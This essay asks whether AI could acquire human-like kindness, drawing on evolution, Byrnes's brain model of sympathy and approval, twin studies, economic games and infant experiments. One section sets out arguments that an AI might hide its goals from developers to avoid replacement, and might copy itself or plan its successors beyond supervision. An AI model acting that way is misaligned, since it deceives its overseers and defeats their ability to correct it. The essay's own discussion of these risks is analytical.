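An octopus can open a jar to get at a crab and learn its way through a maze, yet most octopuses live largely alone. In many species the mother dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young never know a parent. Octopuses that live like this have no long-term partners, little use for a reputation and no shared care of their young. They show that flexible problem-solving can evolve without any of the conditions that favour kindness. But octopuses are not generally intelligent, so they can't show that general intelligence could also evolve without those conditions.

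Intelligence doesn't reliably go with generosity among more social animals either. Ravens are among the most intelligent birds, but *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* found that they rarely gave another raven a useful token when they gained nothing by it. Marmosets have small brains for their size, yet in captive tests they share up to 80 percent of the food items they obtain, according to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*. Among the primates in the sliding-board test, species with bigger brains gave slightly less. Solitary animals can also be helpful. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* describes a test in which orangutans, which spend much of their time alone, handed tools to distressed partners, while bonobos did not.

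Small design details can change the results of such tests. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reviews one comparison in which five-year-olds failed to choose the option that also rewarded a partner, though children of about that age fed each other with the sliding board. Failure in a single test is therefore weak evidence that an animal doesn't care about others.

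General intelligence may still have depended on kindness in the one lineage that has both. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, argue that shared care came before the large human brain. Children with large brains take longer to grow up, so mothers needed help to raise them fast enough to sustain the population. Thornton and his colleagues had criticized an earlier version of this argument, saying that the resources helpers free up can go to anything, including more babies. Marmosets and tamarins seem to have used them that way. Those monkeys split from their independently breeding relatives 20 to 22 million years ago, over three times as long ago as humans split from chimpanzees, and their brains are still small.

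If Burkart and her colleagues are right, we should expect some kindness in other slow-growing, big-brained animals too, because somebody has to look after their young. Human kindness would then be less of a fluke among evolved minds. But this would give us no reason to expect kindness in AI, because a system that takes months to train needs chips, which a company can buy, rather than care from others of its kind.

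### The case for an accident

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that kindness would appear again even if evolution started over with primates. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to the small groups in which humans evolved, where people had little ability to deceive one another or to track exactly how they were related. Another supplement adds that humans reused their own brains to model other brains, and that religions preaching concern for everyone later spread. Biologists can't rerun human history, so the evidence on each factor is indirect.

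**Empathy.** Yudkowsky and Soares trace the way people wince at a stranger's pain to ancestral primates, but suspect that the real story is more complicated and may go back long before them. The biology supports that suspicion. When two animals do a task together, each may automatically represent the other's part as well as its own. Burkart and her colleagues report in their 2025 paper that several primates and rats do this, and that the ability is unrelated to brain size. It is different from wincing at another's pain, but it suggests that modelling a partner is common among social mammals. If so, an evolved animal didn't need much luck to acquire it. The ability can't be enough to produce kindness, though, because chimpanzees are good at working out what rivals are doing and use the skill to compete. None of this affects the argument about AI, which starts without a brain like ours.

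Small groups probably favoured friendship, because reciprocity and reputation work best where people meet often and know how the others have behaved. But many primates live in small, stable groups without becoming generous to everyone in them. Small groups make kindness easier to maintain, and the motive has to come from something else, perhaps shared care.

Hamilton's rule shows how an inability to recognise kin precisely could widen kindness. Suppose half of a woman's companions are full siblings and half are unrelated, and she can't tell which are which. Their average relatedness to her is 1/4. If helping a companion reduces her own reproduction by 1 unit and increases the companion's by 3, the benefit weighted by relatedness is 0.75, less than her loss, so selection favours helping nobody. If the companion gains 5, the weighted benefit is 1.25, and selection favours helping everyone.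 If she could tell them apart, selection would favour helping only her siblings in both cases. Poor kin recognition therefore leads to broad kindness only where most companions are relatives or help provides a large benefit relative to the helper's loss. Something like this seems to happen in nature. Groups of cooperative breeders consist mostly of family, and Burkart and her colleagues note that unrelated animals who join them often behave just like the related helpers. Such imprecision is unremarkable, since natural selection tends to favour a rough cue, such as who grew up nearby, when it works well enough.

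Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the belief that all souls are equal spread partly because it made Christians want to convert distant peoples, and that nobody yet knows whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without such a faith. They are right that concern for all humanity is recent as a public norm, but the idea has arisen more than once. In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi taught impartial care for everyone. Buddhists in India preached compassion for all living things, and the Greek Stoics described humanity as one community. Thinkers with little or no contact reached similar conclusions, which suggests that people who already care about their neighbours can be argued into caring about strangers. Chance may have determined which religion made the argument popular.

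The urge to help infants and companions looks less accidental than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, since something like it seems to have arisen separately in humans, marmosets and magpies. Their case is stronger that humans came to help helpless strangers by luck, because no other species is known to have extended the urge nearly as far. The animal evidence also supports their view that kindness is more likely in an alien species than in an AI, because every animal that gives freely had ancestors with young to feed or companions to rely on, and an AI has no such ancestors.

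### Breeders instead of nature

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. Natural selection occurs when systems vary, some spread more than others, and later ones inherit features from earlier ones, and AI systems meet all these conditions. Relatedness and reciprocity normally limit selfishness, but he doubts that either would protect people from far more capable systems. The woman in the desert has nothing to gain from sharing her water, and in his view a superintelligence would likewise have nothing to gain from helping humanity.

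The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that this kind of selection is closer to domestication. On the usual definition, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Selfish animals tend to leave more young in the wild, but a farmer may not let a dog that bites breed at all. AI developers likewise decide which systems to copy, change or delete. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition between companies could distort these choices, but point out that airlines and nuclear power companies also compete, and both industries became much safer as customers and regulators demanded it.

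This argument is a good answer to the claim that selection will make AI selfish by default, but it is a weaker reason to expect kindness, because breeders get whatever they select for. Armies might breed AI systems for lethality, as some people have bred dogs for aggression, and Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". They also admit that AI developers understand their systems poorly, though they note that farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

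Boudry and Friederich are less convincing on deception. An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its motives, but they object that this argument is circular, because only an AI that was already selfish would do so. Yet a system whose only goal was to prove theorems would also have a reason to hide that goal from developers who planned to replace it, because a system with a different goal would prove fewer theorems. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set aside this kind of reasoning, in which survival is useful for almost any goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares mainly rely on it.

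They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they copied themselves and competed for computing power without human supervision. But they doubt that a superintelligence would leave its development to blind selection for long, and expect it to plan its successors instead. In that case, whether later systems were kind would depend on whether the first one to plan its successors wanted them to be.

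## What neuroscience has found of the mechanism

Turner wanted to know what happens inside a person who comes to care about someone, which evolutionary theory doesn't explain. Neuroscientists have found some relevant circuits in mice. Byrnes has proposed how the whole mechanism might work in humans, but the most important parts of his proposal haven't been tested.

*Two subsystems* holds that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain and starts life without any knowledge of the world. Genes specify the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, in much more detail. It is hard to explain how the Steering Subsystem's fixed circuits can respond to something a person has learned.

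### Connecting inborn circuits to learned ideas

Suppose Ana gets a text message saying that her friend Tom has broken his wrist, and she immediately feels bad. Her genes can't have wired the thought "Tom is hurt" to an unpleasant feeling, because the neurons that represent Tom took on that role only after she met him. The hypothalamus can't interpret the text message either. Byrnes calls explaining this link a symbol grounding problem. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* adds that it isn't enough to say that the brain learns the link, because learning needs a signal that shows when the answer is right.

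Goslings have a simpler version of the problem. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object nearby, which is nearly always its mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude inborn detector responds to anything roughly mother-like and, while active, trains a group of neurons to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops permanently, but those neurons keep responding to that particular object. Their output follows a fixed path to inborn circuits, which can reward the gosling for staying close to the object.

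Byrnes thinks the human brain has many groups of neurons like this, which he calls Thought Assessors or short-term predictors. Each one learns to predict a particular inborn reaction, such as crying, flinching or getting goosebumps. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, writes in his Asterisk essay that there may be hundreds or thousands of them. A man whose brainstem reacts to the sight of a scuttling spider will learn to react to the word "spider" too. His predictors can set off the reaction by themselves, so he jumps when someone tells him there is a spider behind him.

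In this model, a thought alone can produce a real reward or punishment. If it could not, as Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1*, a man who saw a spider could make himself feel better by closing his eyes, and would soon learn to. Marblestone cites songbirds as evidence that brains can compute rewards from something learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised song, and they stop responding this way when the bird sings to a mate.

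### A friend's pain

Ana's brain could recognise Tom's pain by reusing what it has learned about her own. Thinking about his broken wrist activates some of the same neurons as thinking about breaking hers, so a predictor trained on her pain should also respond to his, though less strongly.

Ordinary learning would gradually remove that response, because Tom's injuries don't hurt Ana's wrist. Suppose the predictor initially responds to his pain 40 percent as strongly as to hers, and each false alarm weakens this response by a tenth. After 20 false alarms, it would be down to about 5 percent. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this by briefly switching off the training. If Tom comes to the door holding his wrist, the sequence would be roughly this:

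1. Inborn detectors in Ana's brainstem respond to his face and voice and turn on a signal that she is thinking about another person.
2. Her attention goes to Tom and, for a fraction of a second, away from the sensations of her own body.
3. The part of her cortex that represents feelings settles on whatever best fits the sight of Tom, which is pain.
4. A predictor trained on her own displeasure responds. The brain doesn't correct it, because training happens only while she is attending to her own body.
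5. The Steering Subsystem receives the two signals together, one for another person and one for displeasure. A further inborn signal marks Tom as a friend, so it produces a negative reward.

Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward. It also explains the text message, because a different predictor learns to turn on the signal for another person when Ana merely thinks of someone. Byrnes distinguishes this brief, involuntary process from ordinary empathy, in which someone may spend minutes imagining how a friend feels.

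Byrnes gives no equation, but his description amounts roughly to this:

reward = friendship × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

Let friendship range from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and pleasure from −1 for agony to +1 for delight. If Tom is Ana's friend, his pain is −0.8, and the encounter has an importance of 0.5, her reward is 1 × 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4. If he were her enemy, the same pain would give her a reward of +0.4. If he were a stranger with a friendship value of 0.1, her reward would be −0.04, which she might hardly notice.

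Berg suspected that the capacity to love a neighbour might come with a capacity to hate the neighbour's killer. In Byrnes's model, engineers could keep compassion and remove spite by never letting the friendship value fall below zero. But Byrnes also attributes much of people's readiness to punish wrongdoers to negative friendship values, so an AI without them might be slow to take a victim's side.

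Sympathy Reward gives Ana a reason to help Tom, but it also gives her a reason to stop thinking about him, since either would end the unpleasant feeling. She could also come to see him as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, or persuade herself that he is fine. Byrnes is more puzzled that people don't always look away. Part of his explanation is that anxiety holds their attention, and that they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

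He compares the choice to finding litter in a park. Most people might pick up one piece, but they would sit somewhere else if someone had emptied a whole skip there. Pope hoped that engineers could make the human mechanism for caring much stronger than it is in people. If Byrnes is right, strengthening Sympathy Reward alone could produce an AI that is very good at not noticing suffering.

### A friend's praise

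Ana drives Tom to hospital, and in the waiting room he looks at her and thanks her. Byrnes thinks the human brainstem has an inborn detector for eye contact. When someone looks Ana in the eye, he is almost always thinking about her. The circuit that made Tom's pain unpleasant for her now responds to his gratitude, and the resulting reward strengthens her thoughts about Tom being pleased with her. After many such moments, she wants the people she likes to think well of her. Byrnes calls this Approval Reward, and in his account it requires no additional circuit.

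He divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want my friends to be happy | Approval Reward: I want my friends to think well of me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick fights with my enemies |

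People can also get a little Approval Reward by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes thinks that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that this is what we call pride. A cashier who finds a wallet might return it even though nobody saw her pick it up, because she enjoys being someone her late grandmother would have been proud of.

Approval Reward also restrains sympathy. Someone who wanted only to reduce unhappiness might slip antidepressants into a miserable friend's coffee. Most people would be ashamed to do that, and Byrnes attributes their reluctance largely to Approval Reward. But what people feel proud of depends on whom they admire, and it could be honesty, ruthlessness or wearing baggy jeans, so engineers who gave an AI this drive would have to decide whose approval it should want. They would also need to know whether the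 drive would last once the AI no longer depended on anyone's opinion.

One reader doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish those who break norms. The reader argued that if nobody had ever been punished for dishonesty, punishing a liar would not show that you value honesty, so it would earn you no approval. Byrnes answered that anger probably begins in ordinary conflicts, such as when one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi. Once everyone has learned that people get angry about things they consider bad, anger at a liar shows that you value honesty. He admitted that he hadn't worked out in detail how, in such a conflict, one sister comes to see the other as an enemy.

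Byrnes's impression is that compassion and the wish for admiration vary fairly independently between people, even though the model attributes both to one circuit. He suggests that a person whose circuit responds mainly to eye contact will come to crave admiration, while someone whose circuit also responds to a voice across the room will become more compassionate. This explanation is flexible enough to fit almost any personality after the fact, but researchers could test it by measuring how strongly people react to eye contact and to distant voices and comparing the results with how they treat others.

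### How much people inherit

Pope and Turner's shard theory gives learning a larger role. Byrnes agrees that people learn most of what they want, but he thinks the inborn part is more intricate than the crude rewards Pope and Turner have in mind. He guesses that describing human reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

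His guess partly reflects the size of the genome, which has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much. Genes therefore can't set every connection separately. But one participant in the debate pointed out that a short program can produce a very long output, so this calculation doesn't show that people learn most of what is in their brains.

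The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller published a critique of shard theory in 2022, based on behaviour genetics. He thought the theory came close to treating the mind as a blank slate. He argued that if experience built most human values, genetic differences should matter less as children grow up, but they matter more. Brain-imaging studies also find genetic influences throughout the cortex, not only in the older regions that supply rewards.

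Most of the evidence about inheritance comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so a trait that depends on genes should be more similar in identical pairs. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives a rough estimate of heritability, which is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes. Rushton and colleagues gave questionnaires to 573 pairs of adult British twins in the 1980s. Altruism scores had a correlation of 0.53 in identical pairs and 0.25 in fraternal pairs:

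2 × (0.53 − 0.25) = 0.56

By this estimate, genes accounted for a little over half of the differences in altruism. Growing up in the same home seemed to make almost no difference, since the identical twins' correlation was about what genes alone would produce. In a 2020 review of twin studies, Abramson and colleagues estimated heritability at about 48 percent for sharing other people's feelings and 27 percent for understanding them.

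Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin found the pattern Miller had in mind. They asked the parents of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins how kind and helpful their children were. Genes accounted for 32 percent of the differences in these ratings at age two and 61 percent at age seven, while the effect of a shared home fell from 47 percent to 3 percent.

These figures may partly reflect how people describe themselves and their children. Cesarini and colleagues instead had Swedish and American twins play a game with real money, in which players decide how much to trust each other and how much to give back. Genes accounted for only 10 to 20 percent of the differences in how they played, but a single game is a noisy measure, and noise lowers such estimates.

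Pope replied that genes probably explain about half of the variation in people's values, and that shard theory is about how genes have this effect, not how large it is. Byrnes wasn't surprised that heritability rises with age. In his view, someone whose inborn rewards make a certain way of life appealing may need years to come across it, but by adulthood, people with similar rewards will have tried many things and settled on similar ones.

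Both replies seem right, because twin studies, like other comparisons between people, can't measure what everyone shares. Genes build hands, but the heritability of having two hands is close to zero, because most people with only one lost the other in an accident. A high heritability for altruism could come from one crude reward that varies in strength or from 50 specialised mechanisms.

The three views nevertheless differ on how much engineers would have to copy. If shard theory is right, engineers could use a short list of simple rewards and spend most of their effort arranging the right experiences. On Byrnes's view, they would also need to copy, accurately or with edits, circuits that nobody has yet described. Miller's view implies the most work, since engineers might need separate mechanisms for recognising relatives, detecting cheats and much else. He also expects evolution to have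 made human reward circuits hard for other people to manipulate, since anyone whose desires were easy to rewrite would have been easy to exploit. An AI might need the same protection.

Cell atlases suggest that the brain's inborn circuits are intricate rather than crude. Researchers built the first complete cell atlas of the mouse brain from more than 32 million cells, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review of such atlases, reports that neurons are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex mostly repeats the same few designs. The review concludes that the brain has a learning part, which grows by making more copies of the same cell types, and a steering part, which grows by adding new types.

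This fits Byrnes's model but isn't independent support for his interpretation, because Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. The variety of cell types also has other uses. Swallowing alone requires circuits that coordinate dozens of muscles and keep food out of the airway, so we can't tell from the number of cell types how many have anything to do with kindness.

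### Circuits in mice and injuries in people

Virgin male mice usually attack pups. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard reported that a group of cells in the hypothalamus that produce the signalling molecule galanin controls how mice treat pups. When the researchers destroyed these cells, both males and females became much worse parents. When they used light to activate the cells in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and began to groom them. Since the males needed no training, this is some of the clearest evidence that inborn circuits can make one animal look after another.

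Dulac's laboratory has also found hypothalamic cells that regulate the need for company. Asterisk describes how isolation puts a mouse in an unpleasant state that leads it to seek out other mice and interact with them more when reunited. Some of the cells are active during isolation and others during the reunion, much as separate cells respond to hunger and to a meal. Touch seems to matter a great deal. Mice that could see, hear and smell their companions through a perforated divider, but couldn't touch them properly, still behaved as if they had been alone. However, a lonely animal may want company without caring how its companions feel.

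In 2025 Sun and colleagues described behaviour closer to helping. When they put mice in a cage with an anaesthetised companion, the mice spent about 47 percent of a 13-minute session interacting with it, first sniffing and grooming, then biting its mouth and pulling its tongue. When the researchers had placed a small plastic ball in the companion's mouth, the mice removed it in about 80 percent of cases. Companions that received this attention woke sooner. Mice did more for familiar animals than for strangers, and neurons that release the hormone oxytocin helped to control the behaviour. Even so, the mice may simply have had an urge to lick and pull at a companion that didn't respond, with no concern for how it felt.

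In 2014 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats would free a trapped rat of a strain they had lived with, but not one of an unfamiliar strain. White rats raised from birth with black-and-white ones freed black-and-white strangers but not white ones. Apparently the rats had learned to treat the strain they grew up with as friends, even when that excluded their own. Byrnes thinks his circuit could plausibly exist in rodents, but he doesn't claim these experiments prove it, because a simpler reward would explain them. Rats might just enjoy hearing a contented rat's squeaks, for example.

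Researchers can't destroy or switch on cells in healthy people, so the human evidence comes from patients. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which doctors electrically stimulated the hypothalamus or midbrain and the patient felt despair or shame, or became extremely generous. These cases show that activity in the Steering Subsystem can produce complicated social feelings. But an electrode affects many kinds of cell at once, so we can't tell from these cases which circuit was responsible.

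Brain injuries early in life provide evidence about the learned part. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two young adults with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain. A car had run over one at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. They grew up in stable homes with well-educated parents, and their siblings developed normally, but both patients lied and stole, showed little remorse and neglected their own children. People who suffer similar injuries as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually still explain what would be right, whereas these two patients reasoned about moral problems roughly as ten-year-olds do.

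Two patients could be unusual, but Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar contrast in a larger group in 2014. People with early damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex were more willing than others to approve of breaking a rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. People with damage to the same area in adulthood rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did. The area seems to matter most while a person is learning to take others into account, and adults can keep much of what they have learned after the area is damaged.

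This fits Byrnes's guess that the predictors that detect other people's feelings are in or near this region. It fits shard theory equally well, since it also assumes people learn their values in the cortex. Someone who believed evolution had built a specialised moral mechanism in the prefrontal cortex would have expected the same result.

### Chimpanzees in houses and children in orphanages

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a chimpanzee aged seven and a half months, and raised her alongside their ten-month-old son Donald. Gua wore clothes, slept in a bed and at first responded to spoken requests better than Donald did. The experiment ended after nine months, long before she was strong enough to be dangerous. Travis, a chimpanzee in Connecticut, lived with a human family from infancy, ate at the table and appeared in television commercials. In 2009, when he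 was about 13, he attacked his owner's friend and destroyed most of her face and both her hands.

Home-raised chimpanzees are an imperfect test of upbringing. They grow up without other chimpanzees, which could itself harm them, and many pet chimpanzees stay calm until their owners give them up. But human children also have tempers and grow strong, and those raised in the same kind of home usually become adults who don't attack visitors. A loving home can't supply whatever the chimpanzee lacks, and good training data may not be enough for an AI that lacks the equivalent of human drives.

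Romanian orphanages show what can happen when children with human instincts grow up without enough care. Staff worked in shifts and each looked after many children, so few children had an adult who reliably cared for them. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2000, studied 136 children aged about six months to two and a half years. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to foster families and left the others in the care they would have received anyway. Random assignment matters because foster parents might otherwise have picked the friendliest children.

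At age three and a half, 49 percent of the foster children were securely attached to their caregiver, meaning they sought comfort from that person and were calmed by it. So were 18 percent of children assigned to ordinary institutional care and 65 percent of local children who had never lived in an institution. Children who moved to a family before age two generally did better than those who moved later.

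Secure attachment and caring about other people are different things. A follow-up at about age 12 measured callousness, including lack of guilt and indifference to others' feelings. Children who had lived in institutions were more callous on average than those who hadn't. Foster care reduced callousness in boys but showed no clear effect across all the children. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that early care affects how children bond, and weaker evidence that it affects how much they care about others.

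Twin studies mostly compare ordinary families, so the small effect they seem to find for a shared home may only mean that ordinary homes all provide enough of whatever a child needs. A child who got none of it could still be seriously harmed. An AI would not get it by default, so an engineer would have to find out what it is. The benefit of early placement suggests that the timing may matter as well.

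### What is still unmapped

Byrnes is confident about his two subsystems and the learned predictors. He is less sure about how the brain detects other people's feelings, and calls his account of particular social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". The evidence supports different parts of his model to very different degrees:

| Part of the model | What researchers have measured | What is still a hypothesis |
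|---|---|---|
| Inborn social circuits | Cells in the mouse hypothalamus that control parental care and the need for company | That humans have comparable circuits for sympathy and approval |
| A signal for thinking about another person | Innate visual circuits in the brainstem that respond to faces and movement | That they feed a single signal, perhaps in the front of the hypothalamus |
| Rewards based on something learned | Dopamine neurons in songbirds that compare each note with a remembered song | That human sympathy and pride work in a similar way |
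| Detecting another's feelings | Rodents and people react to others in distress | That the brain briefly ignores its own body and stops training a predictor |
| Friend or enemy | Rats free trapped rats of familiar strains | That one inborn variable reverses the reward; nobody has found its neurons |

Byrnes suggests that researchers could search for the missing signal by first identifying an inborn detector for faces, then tracing which cells it connects to and studying them one by one. A complete wiring diagram would make this much easier. But neuroscientists have not mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal, according to *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an August 2025 proposal by Marblestone and Andrew Payne for IFP, a Washington think tank.

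The largest detailed map so far covers about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, and took more than 150 scientists over seven years. That is about 0.2 percent of a mouse's brain, which is about 500 cubic millimetres, and the visual cortex has little direct role in supplying rewards. The US government's BRAIN CONNECTS programme now aims to map the entire mouse brain, and the human brain at lower resolution, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*.

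Marblestone and Payne want the US government to spend $150 million over five years on maps of five brains from animals with very different social lives. They chose a male and a female mouse; a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs; a territorial tree shrew; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in a colony with a single breeding queen. They think new methods could reduce the cost of mapping one brain from about a billion dollars to closer to $30 million. Payne leads E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops such methods. In October 2025 it released PRISM, which gives neurons distinctive protein labels so that software can follow each one through the tissue.

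Comparing species in this way could help researchers separate circuits for social bonds from the many others in the hypothalamus. But biologists have had a complete wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons since 1986, and still can't fully explain its behaviour. The diagram shows which cells connect, but researchers also need to know what the signals between them do.

Prairie voles can bond with a mate without a working oxytocin receptor. In 2023 Berendzen and colleagues used gene editing to breed voles that lacked one, and these voles still formed pairs and raised young. Decades of drug experiments had suggested that the receptor was necessary for bonding. Other systems may have compensated during development, or the drugs may have affected something else. An engineer who copied the oxytocin system because it seemed to be the source of attachment could miss whatever allowed these voles to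 bond without it.

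## What experiments show about human kindness and its conditions

Economists use the dictator game to study whether people are kind to strangers. One person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to someone else. The other person has no say, never learns who the dictator was and can't reward or punish them. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it.

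### Giving to someone with no say

In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) combined the results of 616 versions of this experiment. On average, dictators gave away about 28 percent of the money. About 36 percent gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half and 5 percent gave everything. Those who gave something therefore gave about 44 percent on average, close to an equal split.

Some of this generosity depends on which choices the experimenter allows. In the usual game, the dictator can only give money or keep it all. In 2007 the economist John List gave each player $5 and the dictator another $5. When dictators could only give, about 70 percent gave something. When they could also take up to $5 from the other player, only about 10 percent gave anything, and many took money. Engel found no significant effect of the option to take across studies, but Zhang and Ortmann rechecked his analysis in 2014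 and found that it does reduce giving, though they confirmed his other results.

Perhaps many dictators who give a dollar mainly want to avoid making the most selfish choice available. Still, List's result is a little less bleak than it looks, because a dictator who could take $5 but doesn't is also giving something up.

Most people who have played the dictator in such experiments have been students in rich countries. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran the dictator game and two others with 2,148 people from 15 populations, for stakes of a day's local wage. The participants included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, who bought none of their food, and wage workers in Missouri, who bought all of theirs. The average gift in the dictator game ranged from 26 to 47 percent of the stake across the populations.

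The researchers were testing two explanations of fairness towards strangers. One is that people apply instincts to strangers that evolved for relatives and long-term partners. The other is that societies that trade with strangers develop norms of fairness, and people who grow up with these norms come to hold them sincerely. The second explanation predicts that people who rely more on markets will give more, and they did. In the researchers' statistical model, dictators in a community that bought all its food gave 17 percentage points more than dictators in a community that bought none. Christian and Muslim dictators gave about 6 points more than others, though that estimate was less certain. The two differences add up to 23 points, slightly more than the gap between the least and most generous populations.

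There were exceptions, such as the Au of Papua New Guinea, who bought almost no food but made fairly high offers. Fair-minded communities may also attract more trade, so markets need not be the cause. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017) points out that Engel found an apparently opposite pattern, in which dictators gave more in less developed societies. This may be because many of his dictators in rich countries were students, who tend to give less than other adults, whereas Henrich and colleagues sampled adults at random from each community.

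If the second explanation is right, Yudkowsky and Soares have a point in treating some modern kindness as a product of history. But Hadza players in the dictator game, who had neither markets nor a world religion, still gave at least a quarter of a day's wage to someone they couldn't identify. A map of the hypothalamus would not explain why one population gives 26 percent and another 47, though it might help explain why every population gives something.

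### Toddlers and clothes pegs

Children start to help before they know anything about markets. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult get into small difficulties in front of 24 children aged 18 months. In one task he dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and couldn't reach it. All but two children helped at least once, usually within ten seconds and before he asked. When he threw the peg down on purpose, they mostly left it there, so they were responding to his difficulty and not just to a peg on the floor.

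Two later experiments examined why young children help. In 2008 Warneken and Tomasello gave some 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped. Once the toys stopped, these children helped in about 53 percent of trials, compared with 89 percent for children who had never received anything. The children apparently had their own reason to help, which the toys had partly replaced. In 2012 Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with physiological arousal, while an adult struggled to reach something. The children's pupils narrowed again after they helped, and also after somebody else did, which suggests that they wanted more than thanks or credit.

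But picking up a peg takes little effort. Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell found in 2010 that toddlers were much slower to help when it meant giving up something of their own. Early helping also doesn't prove that helping is inborn, because parents encourage babies to help and thank them for it from the first year. In 2013 Bailey House and colleagues gave 326 children from six societies the chance to share food, which meant having less themselves. The younger children behaved similarly in all six societies, but from middle childhood they became more like the adults of their own society. The urge to help may not depend on where people grow up, but how much they will give up for others seems to depend on it a good deal.

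### Babies as judges

Some psychologists have argued that babies judge how others behave before they can help anyone. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged six and ten months a wooden shape with eyes that seemed to be trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 26 of the 28 infants reached for the helper. The result became some of the best-known evidence that moral evaluation is inborn.

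ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, repeated the experiment for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Its final sample was 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, from 37 laboratories on five continents. Of the roughly 300 infants who watched the climber, 49 percent chose the helper, about what we would expect if they were reaching at random. The margin of error is roughly six points either way, so the result rules out a preference anywhere near as strong as the one in 2007, as well as the weaker preference, of about two infants in three, that earlier studies had found on average.

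*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) reports contrasting evidence. The team, which includes Hamlin, showed 18 five-day-old babies two videos side by side. In one, a ball pushed another ball up the slope it was trying to climb, and in the other it pushed the climber down. On average the newborns watched the helping video for 46 seconds and the hindering video for 30, and 14 of the 18 watched the helping video for longer. When the ball on the slope was an inert object, only 6 of 18 watched the upward push for longer. In a preregistered repeat of the main test, 14 of 18 newborns again watched the helping video for longer.

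It is hard to see how a five-day-old could have learned to tell helping from hindering. But the newborn tests were small, like the 2007 study, whose result was even more lopsided. In the first of the two newborn tests, the difference disappeared by the second viewing. And a baby who looks at something longer doesn't necessarily approve of it.

The best-known evidence that babies are born able to judge good and bad behaviour no longer supports that claim, although some weaker evidence now does. The evidence that toddlers help is unaffected. But if babies are not born with this ability, engineers who want to copy the human mechanism won't find the ability in the brain's reward circuits, and an AI would have to learn it.

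### Paying into a common fund

Dictators can't lose money because somebody else is selfish. In a public-goods game they can. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, put students into groups of four and gave each one 20 tokens, to keep or to contribute to a shared project. Each student's payoff was:

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the group's total contribution

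Each token contributed to the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, or 1.6 in all, but its owner gets back only 0.4. If everyone contributes all 20 of their tokens, each member ends up with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one member keeps her 20 while the others contribute everything, she ends up with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and they each get 24. If nobody contributes, they all stay at 20.

Researchers asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. They played only once, so nobody could be trying to build a reputation. Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen were free riders, who gave nothing in every case. Six roughly matched the others up to half the endowment and then cut back. Only one student gave the same positive amount every time, which was one token. Even the conditional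 cooperators gave more than the others' average in just 12 percent of their answers.

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with more than 7,000 people. Across 17 studies, an average of 61 percent were conditional cooperators and 19 percent were free riders, while 4 percent gave the same amount whatever the others did. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that simple altruism does not explain conditional cooperation, since a simple altruist would give the same amount regardless of what others gave.

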